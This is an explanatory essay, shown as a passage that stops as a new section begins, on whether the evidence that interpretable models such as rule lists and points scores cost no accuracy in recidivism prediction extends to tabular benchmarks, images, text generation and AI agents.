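# Does the case that interpretable models cost no accuracy carry over from recidivism prediction to advanced AI?

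## What did the recidivism studies find?

Recidivism is a return to crime by someone the justice system has already dealt with. A recidivism score estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, usually within two or three years. Judges, parole boards and correctional authorities use these scores when deciding on detention, release and supervision. Most of the instruments are checklists of risk factors. Lin, Jung and colleagues note in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) that they are used mainly because they are believed to predict reoffending better than an official's unaided judgment. The practice goes back to the 1920s. A model that Burgess published in 1928 gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

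Much of the recent research concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which is sold by Northpointe (now equivant). Officials used it to assess more than a million offenders between 1998 and early 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). COMPAS rates each person from 1 to 10, and its formula is a trade secret.

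From about 2015, several groups of researchers found that, on the data they had, a formula anyone can read predicted rearrest as well as models people cannot follow. This result became a main support for the broader position in machine learning that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones. Whether that position also holds for systems that work on images, language or long sequences of actions depends first on what the recidivism studies measured.

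### Interpretable models, black boxes and explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, defines an interpretable model as one whose makers have constrained its form so that people can follow how it reaches its output. The constraint may be severe, as in a list of three rules that a judge could memorize, or light, as in a model that must never lower its risk estimate when the number of past arrests goes up. The word "interpretable" therefore means little without a statement of how much of the model people can follow.

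A black box is a model that people cannot follow. It may be too complicated for anyone to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, or its owner may keep it secret, even if it is simple. COMPAS is secret, and Rudin judges from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if the company published it.

The owner of a black box can also offer an after-the-fact explanation, typically a second, simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs. Rudin objects that such explanations are not fully faithful, meaning that they do not always describe what the black box actually computes. A perfectly faithful imitation would make the black box unnecessary, so in practice the imitation falls short somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Even an imitation that matched every output could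 be unfaithful, since two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the rules the reader sees are the ones that produce the prediction.

### A rule list and a points score

The best-known example comes from Broward County, Florida. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica had collected COMPAS scores and criminal histories there for an investigation of racial bias, and Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used the same records to learn this model:

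1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Two invented defendants show how the list works. A man of 22 with two prior offenses is too old for rule 1 but fits rule 2, so the list predicts arrest and the remaining rules do not matter. A woman of 45 with three prior offenses is too old for rules 1 and 2, and rule 3 requires more than three priors, so the last line applies and predicts no arrest. She or her lawyer could check this in seconds. They could also see that one more prior offense would have reversed the prediction, and that her job and neighborhood did not affect it.

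The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm found it. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) searches for the list that minimizes

$$\frac{\text{people misclassified}}{\text{people in the training data}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where λ is the price of a rule. Angelino and colleagues mostly set λ at 0.005 for Broward, which means that an extra rule has to cut the error by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 people out of the 6,217 in a training set. There were some 122 candidate conditions to combine, far too many for a search through every possible list. CORELS therefore computes, for each unfinished list, the best value that any continuation could reach, and discards the list with all its continuations once that value is worse than the best complete list so far. When nothing remains to search, the surviving list comes with a proof that no other list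 of this kind scores better on the training data. Rudin reports that the Broward search took under a minute.

Older tree-building algorithms add one condition at a time without searching the alternatives, so when a small tree predicts badly, nobody knows whether a bigger model is needed or the algorithm missed a good small one. The CORELS proof removes that doubt for rule lists, though not for other forms of model.

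Criminal justice agencies are more used to points than to rules. An algorithm called RiskSLIM (Risk-Calibrated Supersparse Linear Integer Models) learns point scores from data, and Rudin gives this one for arrest within three years of release from prison:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
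| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Suppose a man leaves prison at 23 with six prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance. He gets one point for having at least two arrests, another for having at least five, and a third for his age. His total is 3, and his estimated risk of arrest is 88.1%. If he were 41 with the same record, he would lose the point for youth and lose another for being older, so his total would be 1 and his estimated risk 50.0%. The model converts points to risk with a logistic curve, so each additional point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

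### How the simple models compared with COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts, learned a list from nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new crime.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used logistic regression, a much older method that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* lists their seven inputs as sex, age, the charge, its degree, adult priors, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanors. The accuracy figures for this comparison come from Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019). Lin and colleagues later repeated the comparison on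 a smaller sample with five inputs. All three comparisons test predictions of whether Broward defendants would commit a new crime within two years.

| Study | People | Inputs to the simple model | Simple model correct | COMPAS correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelino and colleagues | 6,907 | 13 yes/no features | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Dressel and Farid | 7,214 | 7 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | 1,000 | 5 | 68% | 65% |

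The rule lists' half-point lead is not meaningful, because accuracy varied by almost two points from one tenth of the data to another. An accuracy of 66% is also unimpressive. About 46% of the people in Angelino and colleagues' sample faced a new charge, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

The lists that produced the 66.5% also differ slightly from the one printed above. Most use an age band of 21 to 22 in rule 2, and about three in ten add a fourth rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors.

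When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offenses as inputs, CORELS returned the same rule list all ten times. The list predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offenses and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. Dressel and Farid got nearly the same performance as COMPAS from a regression on those two inputs.

Dressel and Farid drew more attention for another finding, that online volunteers with no expertise did about as well as COMPAS. That finding has held up less well. *Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods?* reports that statistical methods beat the volunteers in important ways on the same 7,214 defendants, and Lin and colleagues found that people did clearly worse than statistical methods on three other sets of cases. The argument about interpretable models depends only on the two-input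 formula, so the volunteers' performance matters little to it.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the shared data, in the files that ProPublica built to study two-year recidivism, which is the outcome in all three comparisons. Each study tested the simple models and COMPAS on the same records, so the error probably casts more doubt on the percentages than on the tie between them.

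### What a tie with COMPAS can show

Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS from surveys and theory, not with a standard machine-learning algorithm. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) report in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that the company collects up to 137 variables, mostly by questionnaire, condenses some of them into subscales, and takes a weighted sum of the subscales and two ages. A tie with COMPAS therefore shows that secrecy and a long questionnaire added no accuracy in Broward County. It doesn't show that simple machine learning beats complex machine learning, because COMPAS is not a complex learned model, and a random forest or a neural network might have done better.

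The company disputes the claim that its risk assessment uses 137 variables. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the journal that published Dressel and Farid, equivant wrote that most of those items assess a person's needs, such as treatment, and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, writing for the company in 2020, made the same objection to Rudin, Wang and Coker. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and answer them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), and concede part of the objection, that the score for violent recidivism depends on at most 26 of the 137 variables.

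Much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as an input. The published formula for the violent score has five terms (current age, age at first arrest and three subscales), which is close to the company's count of six. The subscales draw on 9, 12 and 5 questionnaire items, which gives the figure of 26. A two-input rule uses fewer inputs by any of these counts, but "2 against 137" exaggerates the difference.

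Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that every agency using COMPAS can see its variables and scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that the defendant cannot. They also said the company had described COMPAS as logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs. That is hard to reconcile with Rudin's description of COMPAS as a hand-designed instrument, but on either description the simple rules matched a model that was itself fairly simple.

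equivant's other objection was about testing. It suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested the two-input model on the same sample, which would flatter it. The suspicion does not touch the CORELS lists, whose accuracy comes from people outside the training data and was within about one percentage point of their training accuracy. equivant's demand for *external* validation is harder to meet. The rule lists learned from Broward's records and then faced other Broward records, while the makers of COMPAS had developed it years before those defendants' cases arose. That is a home advantage for the lists, and nobody should expect the same three rules to do as well in another state. A later comparison, *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), recommends training models separately for each location and updating them over time.

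### Simple against complex learning

The evidence on machine learning itself comes from studies that train different algorithms on the same data. Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with eight other methods on the Broward records. Three of the eight produce models that are hard to read: support vector machines, boosting, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because the other methods ran on default settings and received ages and prior counts already divided into yes/no bands, so they could not use finer detail.

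A larger study addresses part of this worry. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, used 48 yes/no inputs to predict whether 33,796 prisoners, released in 1994 from 15 US states, would be arrested within three years. They repeated this for six outcomes, from any offense (59% of the prisoners) to murder or manslaughter (0.7%). Their own method, SLIM, a forerunner of RiskSLIM, could use at most eight of the inputs, each with a whole number of points between −10 and 10. They compared it with eight other methods at many trade-offs between missed reoffenders and false alarms, since a parole board and a social service may want different trade-offs. SLIM's short scores were often as accurate as the strongest black boxes. When the researchers restored the continuous variables, most methods changed little. A few improved on particular outcomes,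 one by 7.7% on fatal violence, but none improved on every outcome.

In the same study, however, CART and C5.0, two standard algorithms for building decision trees, could not match the accuracy of the black boxes across those settings, and their trees were not always readable. A good simple model existed, but finding it took a purpose-built search that required a lot of computation.

Rudin co-wrote both these studies, so it matters whether others agree. Zeng and colleagues recount that criminologists were already divided in 2013. Berk and Bleich argued that sophisticated methods bring substantial gains in accuracy, while Tollenaar and van der Heijden found no real advantage over logistic regression once the data had been properly prepared. Lin and colleagues studied two other states, where the records held ten further risk factors, such as employment and substance use. The extra inputs barely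 changed the share of correct predictions, but they improved the model's *ranking* of people by risk. Percent correct is too coarse to show that improvement when few people reoffend. The improved model was still a logistic regression, so this result does not favor black boxes. It does suggest that two inputs seemed to be enough partly because Broward's records were limited and partly because researchers measured accuracy by percent correct.

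### What Rudin claims

Rudin's general claim is narrower than its reputation. Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off, and says there is "often no significant difference in performance" between complex classifiers, such as deep networks and random forests, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression and rule lists. Rudin limits this claim to structured (tabular) data, where each feature means something by itself, such as age or number of prior arrests. The comparison also applies only after preprocessing, when people have already turned messy records into good columns. The usual explanation is that many different models predict about equally well on such data, and some of them are likely to be simple.

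"Often" allows for exceptions. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes field may turn out to need a complete black box, but reports none so far in work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk. Rudin's practical conclusion is that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes that are explained afterwards. That conclusion, and the legal mandates Rudin bases on it, therefore rest on experience in those fields and not on a theorem about all data. The claim is weaker still for computer vision. Rudin grants that deep learning brings major gains there and that interpretability is much harder to define, and says only that "some forms of interpretability" can be built into such models without losing accuracy.

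## Why can a simple model match a complex one on such data?

The idea that many different models can fit the same data about equally well goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who called it the Rashomon effect in 2001. The name comes from the 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

The effect appears in a set of loan records that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released for a 2018 competition on explaining black-box models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of model that used the records' 23 features to predict who would default.

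| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 72.0% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine (nonlinear) | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% |

Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the ranking of the models means little. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%. The models relied on the inputs to different degrees. Scrambling one input, an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%.

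### The Rashomon set and random outcomes

To state the idea precisely, take a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the loss of model f on the training data, for example the share of people it misclassifies. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a small margin ε of the lowest loss in the class:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le \min_{g \in F} L(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

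With ε = 0.01, the Rashomon set contains all models within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F in this set.

Random outcomes enlarge the set. Suppose a model is right about a share *a* of people, and chance then reverses the outcome for a share *r* of them, whoever they are. The model is now right about the people it had right whose outcome stood, a(1 − r), and about the people it had wrong whose outcome flipped, (1 − a)r. Its new accuracy is

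$$r + (1 - 2r)\,a$$

so any gap in accuracy between two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2r. At r = 0.3, a complex model with 90% accuracy drops to 66%, and a simple one with 80% drops to 62%. Ten points have become four. By the same arithmetic, a margin of one point now admits every model that would have been up to 2.5 points below the best without the noise.

The remaining gap is then hard to detect with finite data. An accuracy of 66% on a test set of 1,000 people has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the two models make their mistakes independently, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so researchers would want to see a difference of about 3 points before believing it. The four-point gap is just large enough. A gap that began at five points would have shrunk to two, and researchers would miss it in most tests of this size.

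A flip rate of 0.3 is high but plausible. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy. A ten-point gap shrinks to 8.4 points at the lower rate and to 2.3 points at the higher one.

The complex model's real advantage depends on where the randomness comes from. If chance events such as a job offer or an illness decide who reoffends, the complex model can gain only four points, and choosing the simple one loses little accuracy. If the errors are in the records, the complex model still predicts people's actual behavior ten points better, but this larger gap is not visible in the data. Recidivism studies record rearrest rather than crime, so their data probably contain both kinds of noise. A tie in predicting rearrest is therefore weaker evidence of a tie in predicting reoffending.

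### Why a large set should contain a simple model

A large Rashomon set does not have to contain a simple model, but *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions under which it does. The conditions involve a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it, such as all linear models and the points scores with a few whole-number weights.

Their first theorem assumes that at least one simple model comes within γ of the best complex model on the whole population. Then the best simple model on the training data has, with probability of about 1 − δ, a training loss of at most

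$$L^* + \gamma + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where L\* is the true loss of the best complex model, b is the largest possible loss and n is the number of records. With 6,000 records and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 1.6 percentage points. A matching lower bound limits how far the simple model's good training result could be luck. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because nobody has the whole population.

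To suggest how often the assumption might hold, they imagine that the simple models are a random draw from the complex class. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are near-best, a draw of 526 has over a 99% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are near-best, the same chance requires a draw of 5,156. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random.

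A second theorem replaces the random draw with the assumptions that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ of it and that the loss changes smoothly between nearby models. One can then pack the Rashomon set with non-overlapping balls, each containing a simple model. A larger set has room for more balls, so it must contain more simple models.

The argument depends mostly on the closeness condition. If every good complex model has a simple neighbor with nearly the same loss, then a good simple model exists almost by assumption, and the size of the Rashomon set only determines how many there are. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues argue that the condition generally holds for tabular data because shallow trees can approximate deep ones. They also cite a proof that any set of boosted trees equals one deeper tree, but that tree may be far too large to read, so the proof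 doesn't establish that the condition holds.

The empirical support comes from 38 public classification datasets. Semenova, Rudin and Parr ran five algorithms on each, from logistic regression to random forests. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees seven levels deep, with a margin of five percentage points. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the five algorithms performed within about five points of one another, and their test results were within about five points of their training results.

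Two details limit what follows from this. Five points is a generous margin, and a hospital or a bank might care about a one-point difference. And even the "large" ratios were only about one tree in 10<sup>39</sup> or 10<sup>40</sup>. A random draw would then need more than 10<sup>39</sup> models to be likely to include a near-best one, so the random-draw theorem cannot explain why simple models did well on these datasets, and simple models must be much more likely than random ones to be near-best.

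The experiments do support a quick test that Semenova, Rudin and Parr recommend. An analyst first runs several different kinds of algorithm on the data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and the harder search for an interpretable model is worthwhile.

### From noise to simpler models

In the 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues ask why Rashomon sets are often large for data about people. Their answer is a path with four steps:

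1. Random outcomes make a model's loss more variable. A model that is wrong in a share *e* of cases has a loss with variance e(1 − e), and random flips push *e* toward one half, where the variance is highest. They prove this for uniform flips and for some more realistic patterns, including noise that affects one group more than another.
2. When the loss is more variable, training results are a poorer guide to test results. The theorem here is an upper bound on the difference, and the bound grows with the variance.
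3. The analyst notices the difference in cross-validation and moves to a simpler class of models. In a simulation with four datasets, the depth of tree that cross-validation selected fell as the researchers flipped more labels.
4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is near-best. They prove this for decision trees under two assumptions: every leaf of a near-best tree must be right clearly more often than wrong, and the data must include some features that are useless on their own. Across 19 datasets, the ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees or more terms in a linear model.

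They also tested the link between noise and the Rashomon set directly. In 12 datasets they flipped up to 25% of the labels, drew 25 noisy versions at each noise level, and counted the near-best trees of depth four. On average, the number of these trees rose with the noise. COMPAS and FICO, which were noisy to begin with, had more of them than clean datasets such as Car Evaluation.

The papers acknowledge that experiments support the connection more than theorems do, and they give no lower bound on how much the Rashomon set must grow. A simpler model class in these papers is roughly a smaller one, and a model from it may still not be interpretable in a courtroom. For example, an analyst who replaces a boosted model of 500 trees with one of 50 has followed step 3 exactly, but no judge could read either model.

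Rudin, Zhong and colleagues describe a case where the argument fails. If a complicated function generates the labels without noise, the Rashomon set can be tiny, and a simple model will then lose accuracy. A black box's outputs are labels of this kind, so a simple model trained to imitate them usually performs worse than the black box. A simple model trained on the real, noisy outcomes may do just as well. Simple models can also do well without noise when the classes lie far apart, because almost any method can then separate them.

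### When the constraint costs accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, take a more neutral view. Without defining interpretability, they suppose that someone has marked some models in a class as interpretable, and ask what happens when a learning algorithm may choose only among those.

The chosen model's error has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, which would remain even with unlimited data. Estimation error is the extra error from picking the wrong model because the algorithm has only a sample. Restricting the class to interpretable models cannot reduce approximation error, since the best interpretable model is also in the full class. It may well reduce estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to overfit. The restriction can therefore lower accuracy, leave it unchanged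 or raise it, depending on which error changes more.

The size of the dataset can determine which class of models is more accurate. Suppose the best model in the full class is wrong 30% of the time and the best interpretable model 32%. On a small dataset, overfitting adds 5 points to the first and 1 point to the second, so the interpretable model has the lower error rate, 33% against 35%. With 100 times as many records, overfitting adds only 0.5 and 0.1 points if it shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as the standard bounds suggest. The model from the full class then has the lower error rate, 30.5% against 32.1%.

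So a tie on several thousand defendants does not imply a tie on several million. Requiring interpretability hurts accuracy even more when the full class can get almost everything right and the interpretable class cannot. Overfitting in the full class may then shrink much faster, in inverse proportion to the sample size, and the full class can gain on both parts of the error. As the noise argument also suggests, requiring interpretability is most likely to reduce accuracy on problems with hardly any randomness and plenty of data.

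A third problem is that finding a readable model can take too much computation. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, each a list of yes/no conditions that must all hold. People can read such a rule easily, but no known algorithm can reliably find one in a reasonable time as the number of inputs grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The task becomes feasible if the algorithm can instead return a long list of three-part conditions that gives the same answers. With 20 inputs there are up to 64,000 such conditions to choose from, and the list may be unreadable.

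This is a worst case, and searches have been faster in practice. The search for the Broward County rule list was quick, and a modern algorithm found the seven-leaf FICO tree in 8.1 seconds. But the difficulty of the search does explain why older studies often found a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues report that CART, whose trees also fell short in the 15-state study of released prisoners, rarely produces a tree that belongs to the Rashomon set.

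### Repairing the data

The reasoning so far applies to a fixed dataset. Rudin's second argument is that the dataset in a real project can change, and that people who can read a model can use it to find mistakes in the data.

The main example, from Rudin's 2018 paper, is a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The records included free-text repair tickets, accounting data on cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new program of manhole inspections. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading the results, noticing what looked wrong, and processing the data again. This corrected errors in the dataset and exposed false assumptions about how the data were generated. Rudin reports that, in the end, the most accurate predictors were sparse models with meaningful features.

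This is a plausible account of how applied work goes, and it falls outside the analysis of Dziugaite and colleagues, which requires the judgment of what is interpretable to be independent of the training data. But it is weak evidence, because it describes one project from a participant's point of view, and no second team worked on the same grid with black boxes for comparison. It is also mainly an argument for using readable models during development. Once people have repaired the data, anyone can train a black box on the repaired version, and any advantage the complex model has will remain.

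### Tabular data in 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence so far compares simple models with random forests, boosted trees and ordinary neural networks, but black boxes for tabular data have since improved. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful recent comparison. It examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks, kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met its quality standards, and ran 16 kinds of model on them.

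One of the 16 is interpretable in a useful sense. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) predicts with a sum of learned curves, one for each input, plus some terms for pairs of inputs:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j,k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

A reader can plot each curve and see, for example, how the risk of default changes with age. This form constrains a model much less than a three-line rule list does. With 24 inputs, a reader has 24 curves to study, plus the pairs of inputs.

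TabArena rates models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of beating the other model. In the first leaderboard, from June 2025, the EBM scored 1292 after tuning and averaging over several versions, and the top model, a neural network called RealMLP, scored 1569. The gap implies that RealMLP would beat the EBM about 83% of the time. The EBM did better than random forests (1201) and far better than linear models (919).

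An Elo score is based on wins regardless of their size, so results on individual datasets are more informative. The figures below are for tuned and averaged models. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and RMSE is the typical size of an error in a numerical prediction.

| Prediction | Measure | Linear model | EBM | Best other single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
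| Credit card default | AUC (higher is better) | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Credit risk, 1,000 applicants | AUC | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Return of blood donors | AUC | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | AUC | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Strength of concrete | RMSE (lower is better) | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.12 |
| Noise from an airfoil | RMSE | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |

On the two credit datasets, the EBM is within a hundredth of the best model. For blood donors, even the linear model ties with the best. For the airfoil, a physical system measured in a wind tunnel, the EBM's error is 80% larger than the best model's. The noise argument predicts this pattern, but six datasets cannot prove it, and the EBM may also do badly on the airfoil because more than two inputs interact. The airline row suggests that the pattern depends on noise rather than on whether the data concern people.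 Customers' ratings of a flight predict their overall satisfaction almost perfectly, and there the EBM's shortfall from a perfect AUC is nearly three times the best model's.

The benchmark includes no rule lists or points scores, so it doesn't test the strict form of Rudin's position. Some of its developers also built models that it compares, including RealMLP. On the other hand, a few of the EBM's training runs exceeded the one-hour limit, which can only have helped the EBM.

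The newest competitors are tabular foundation models. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. Given a new table, it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. Erickson and colleagues found that version 2 of TabPFN beat the other models by a large margin on the 33 TabArena datasets small enough for it (at most 10,000 training rows). TabPFN also has the best result of any single model on the concrete and airfoil datasets in the table above.

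Two successors have followed, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and *TabPFN-3* (2026), and the size limit has risen. *TabPFN-3* covers all 51 datasets, with up to 100,000 rows. Adding models to the benchmark can only lower the best error on each dataset, so EBMs are probably further behind now than in 2025, unless they have improved too.

Foundation models also weaken step 3 of the noise argument, in which the analyst gives up a complex model because it overfits a small, noisy sample. A model pretrained on millions of other tables can be complex with less risk of overfitting. This may be why TabPFN did so well on small datasets, where simple models should have had their best chance. However, pretraining cannot remove randomness from the outcome, so on noisy data any model has little room to improve accuracy.

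The finding therefore still holds in 2026 for the kind of data that produced it, but no longer for tabular data in general. Even on the original kind of data, a simple model is more often slightly less accurate than a complex one than exactly as accurate.

### The conditions

A simple model can be expected to match a complex one to the extent that:

- chance has a large share in the outcome itself, and not only in the records of it (or the classes are so far apart that any method works);
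- the data are limited, so that the complex model's extra flexibility partly goes into overfitting;
- the inputs mean something individually, so that a short formula can come close to the best complex model;
- an algorithm can find that formula at an acceptable cost;
- the complex model brings no useful knowledge from other data;
- the people who use the predictions can accept a difference of a point or so.

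## What changes when single inputs carry no meaning?

The recidivism models used tabular data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) places raw data, such as images, sound files and text, at the other extreme, where a single pixel, bit or word is of no use alone. Lecture slides of the same name by Rudin, Barnett and colleagues show tabular and raw data as the ends of a spectrum. Very sparse models do well at the tabular end, and neural networks lead at the raw end.

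A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. An analyst could search for the best rule that uses five of them, as CORELS searched for the best rule about age and prior offenses, and anyone could memorize the result. But the rule would be useless, because a small movement of the camera puts different parts of the scene under those five pixels. Single words carry more meaning than single pixels, so a weighted list of words can sort letters by topic or catch a good deal of spam. Still, a rule that looks for "chest" and "pain" in a doctor's notes treats "reports chest pain" and "denies chest pain" alike. Adding "denies" to the rule would fix the problem for that sentence but for few others.

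A model for raw data therefore needs two stages:

$$\text{output} = g(h(x))$$

Here h turns the raw input x into features, and g turns the features into an output. In Broward County, police officers and clerks did the work of h by recording and counting arrests, so the algorithm had only to learn g. An image network learns both, and h usually holds most of its weights. Its g is often a weighted sum, much like logistic regression. A person could read that sum if the features meant something, but training adjusts them only to reduce error, and nothing in that process makes them match ideas that people have words for. An analyst can still make g short, but h remains hard to interpret.

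### Which of the conditions still hold

The recidivism comparisons had noisy outcomes, a few meaningful inputs, a single number as output and a fixed dataset. Other tasks share only some of these conditions.

| Condition | Recognizing images | Generating text | Carrying out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy outcome | Little for everyday objects, more for medical scans | A lot for most words, little for facts | Depends on the surroundings |
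| Few meaningful inputs | No | No | Only where instruments supply named quantities |
| Single number as output | Yes, or a single label | No | No |
| Fixed dataset | In benchmarks, not in hospitals | In training, not in use | No, since each action changes the next input |

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, distinguishes noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, from non-noisy ones, where the inputs determine the outcome. For example, an image that contains a chair always contains a chair. Rudin counts computer vision and language processing as non-noisy and says that enormously complicated networks dominate both but "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems.

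This division rests on examples rather than measurements, and it has exceptions in both directions. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical study of interpretable models in medicine, Grote (2023) notes that the evidence in mammograms is often ambiguous. In one study, radiologists judging whether lesions were malignant reached an AUC of 0.91, so even experts could not always tell from the image. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is an exception in the other direction. It is not noisy, yet Rudin, Zhong and colleagues point out that almost any method does well on it, because the classes lie far apart.

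Image collections also contain wrong labels, but these narrow the measured gap between simple and complex models much less than chance in the outcome does. If a network is right about 90% of photographs and a simple rule about 50%, mislabeling one photograph in twenty at random still leaves a measured gap of 36 points. Someone can also recheck the photographs and correct the labels, which restores the full 40-point gap, but nobody can correct for chance in the outcome that way.

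Rudin's classification of language fits tasks such as deciding whether a review is favorable. Generating text is noisy in Rudin's own sense, since dozens of words could follow "She opened the". Complex models still dominate there, so noise alone can't keep simple models competitive. It hides their disadvantage only while data are limited. A test on 1,000 defendants can barely detect a gap of three percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a test on ten million predicted words could barely detect a gap of 0.03 points, if the errors are independent. Average accuracy also understates the stakes, because the few predictable words can matter most, as when a patient needs the one correct number after "the maximum daily dose is".

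In the noise argument, analysts also switched to simpler models once complex ones overfit. Deep networks often don't require this switch. Grote reports that their performance seems to keep improving as they get deeper, even when they have effectively memorized the training sample, and that there is no widely accepted explanation for this. Grote also attributes most of the recent progress in making image models as robust as human vision to larger training sets. Medical datasets tend to be smaller, partly because privacy rules restrict sharing, but they are growing too. *SurgVIL* (2026) found that adding videos of operations substantially improved surgical robots' performance on real tissue and in unfamiliar settings, though success rates still had much room to improve. Where more data keeps improving performance, simple and complex models that are equally accurate now may not remain so.

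The form of the output also matters. A defendant's score is one number, and a reader can trace how it was produced. A 500-word answer results from several hundred successive choices, each among many thousands of possible words. Explaining one of those choices does little to explain why the answer as a whole recommends, for example, an operation. In their slides, Rudin, Barnett and colleagues leave as an open problem whether a model with multiple outputs can have one true explanation.

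For a model that acts, small differences in accuracy also accumulate. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes 37% of its tasks, and one that is right 98% of the time finishes 13%. A parole board might give up one point of accuracy for a model it can understand, but here losing one point eliminates almost two thirds of the successes. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, which makes the loss smaller.

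Interpretable models have an advantage when the last condition, a fixed dataset, does not hold. Grote describes networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A model for diabetic eye disease surpassed specialists during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. An interpretable model might perform better in the hospital despite scoring lower on the benchmark. Grote is right to call this an empirical argument rather than one of principle, and only tests in hospitals can settle it.

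### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Whether interpretability costs accuracy on raw data depends on what the word means, and the literature uses it in at least three ways.

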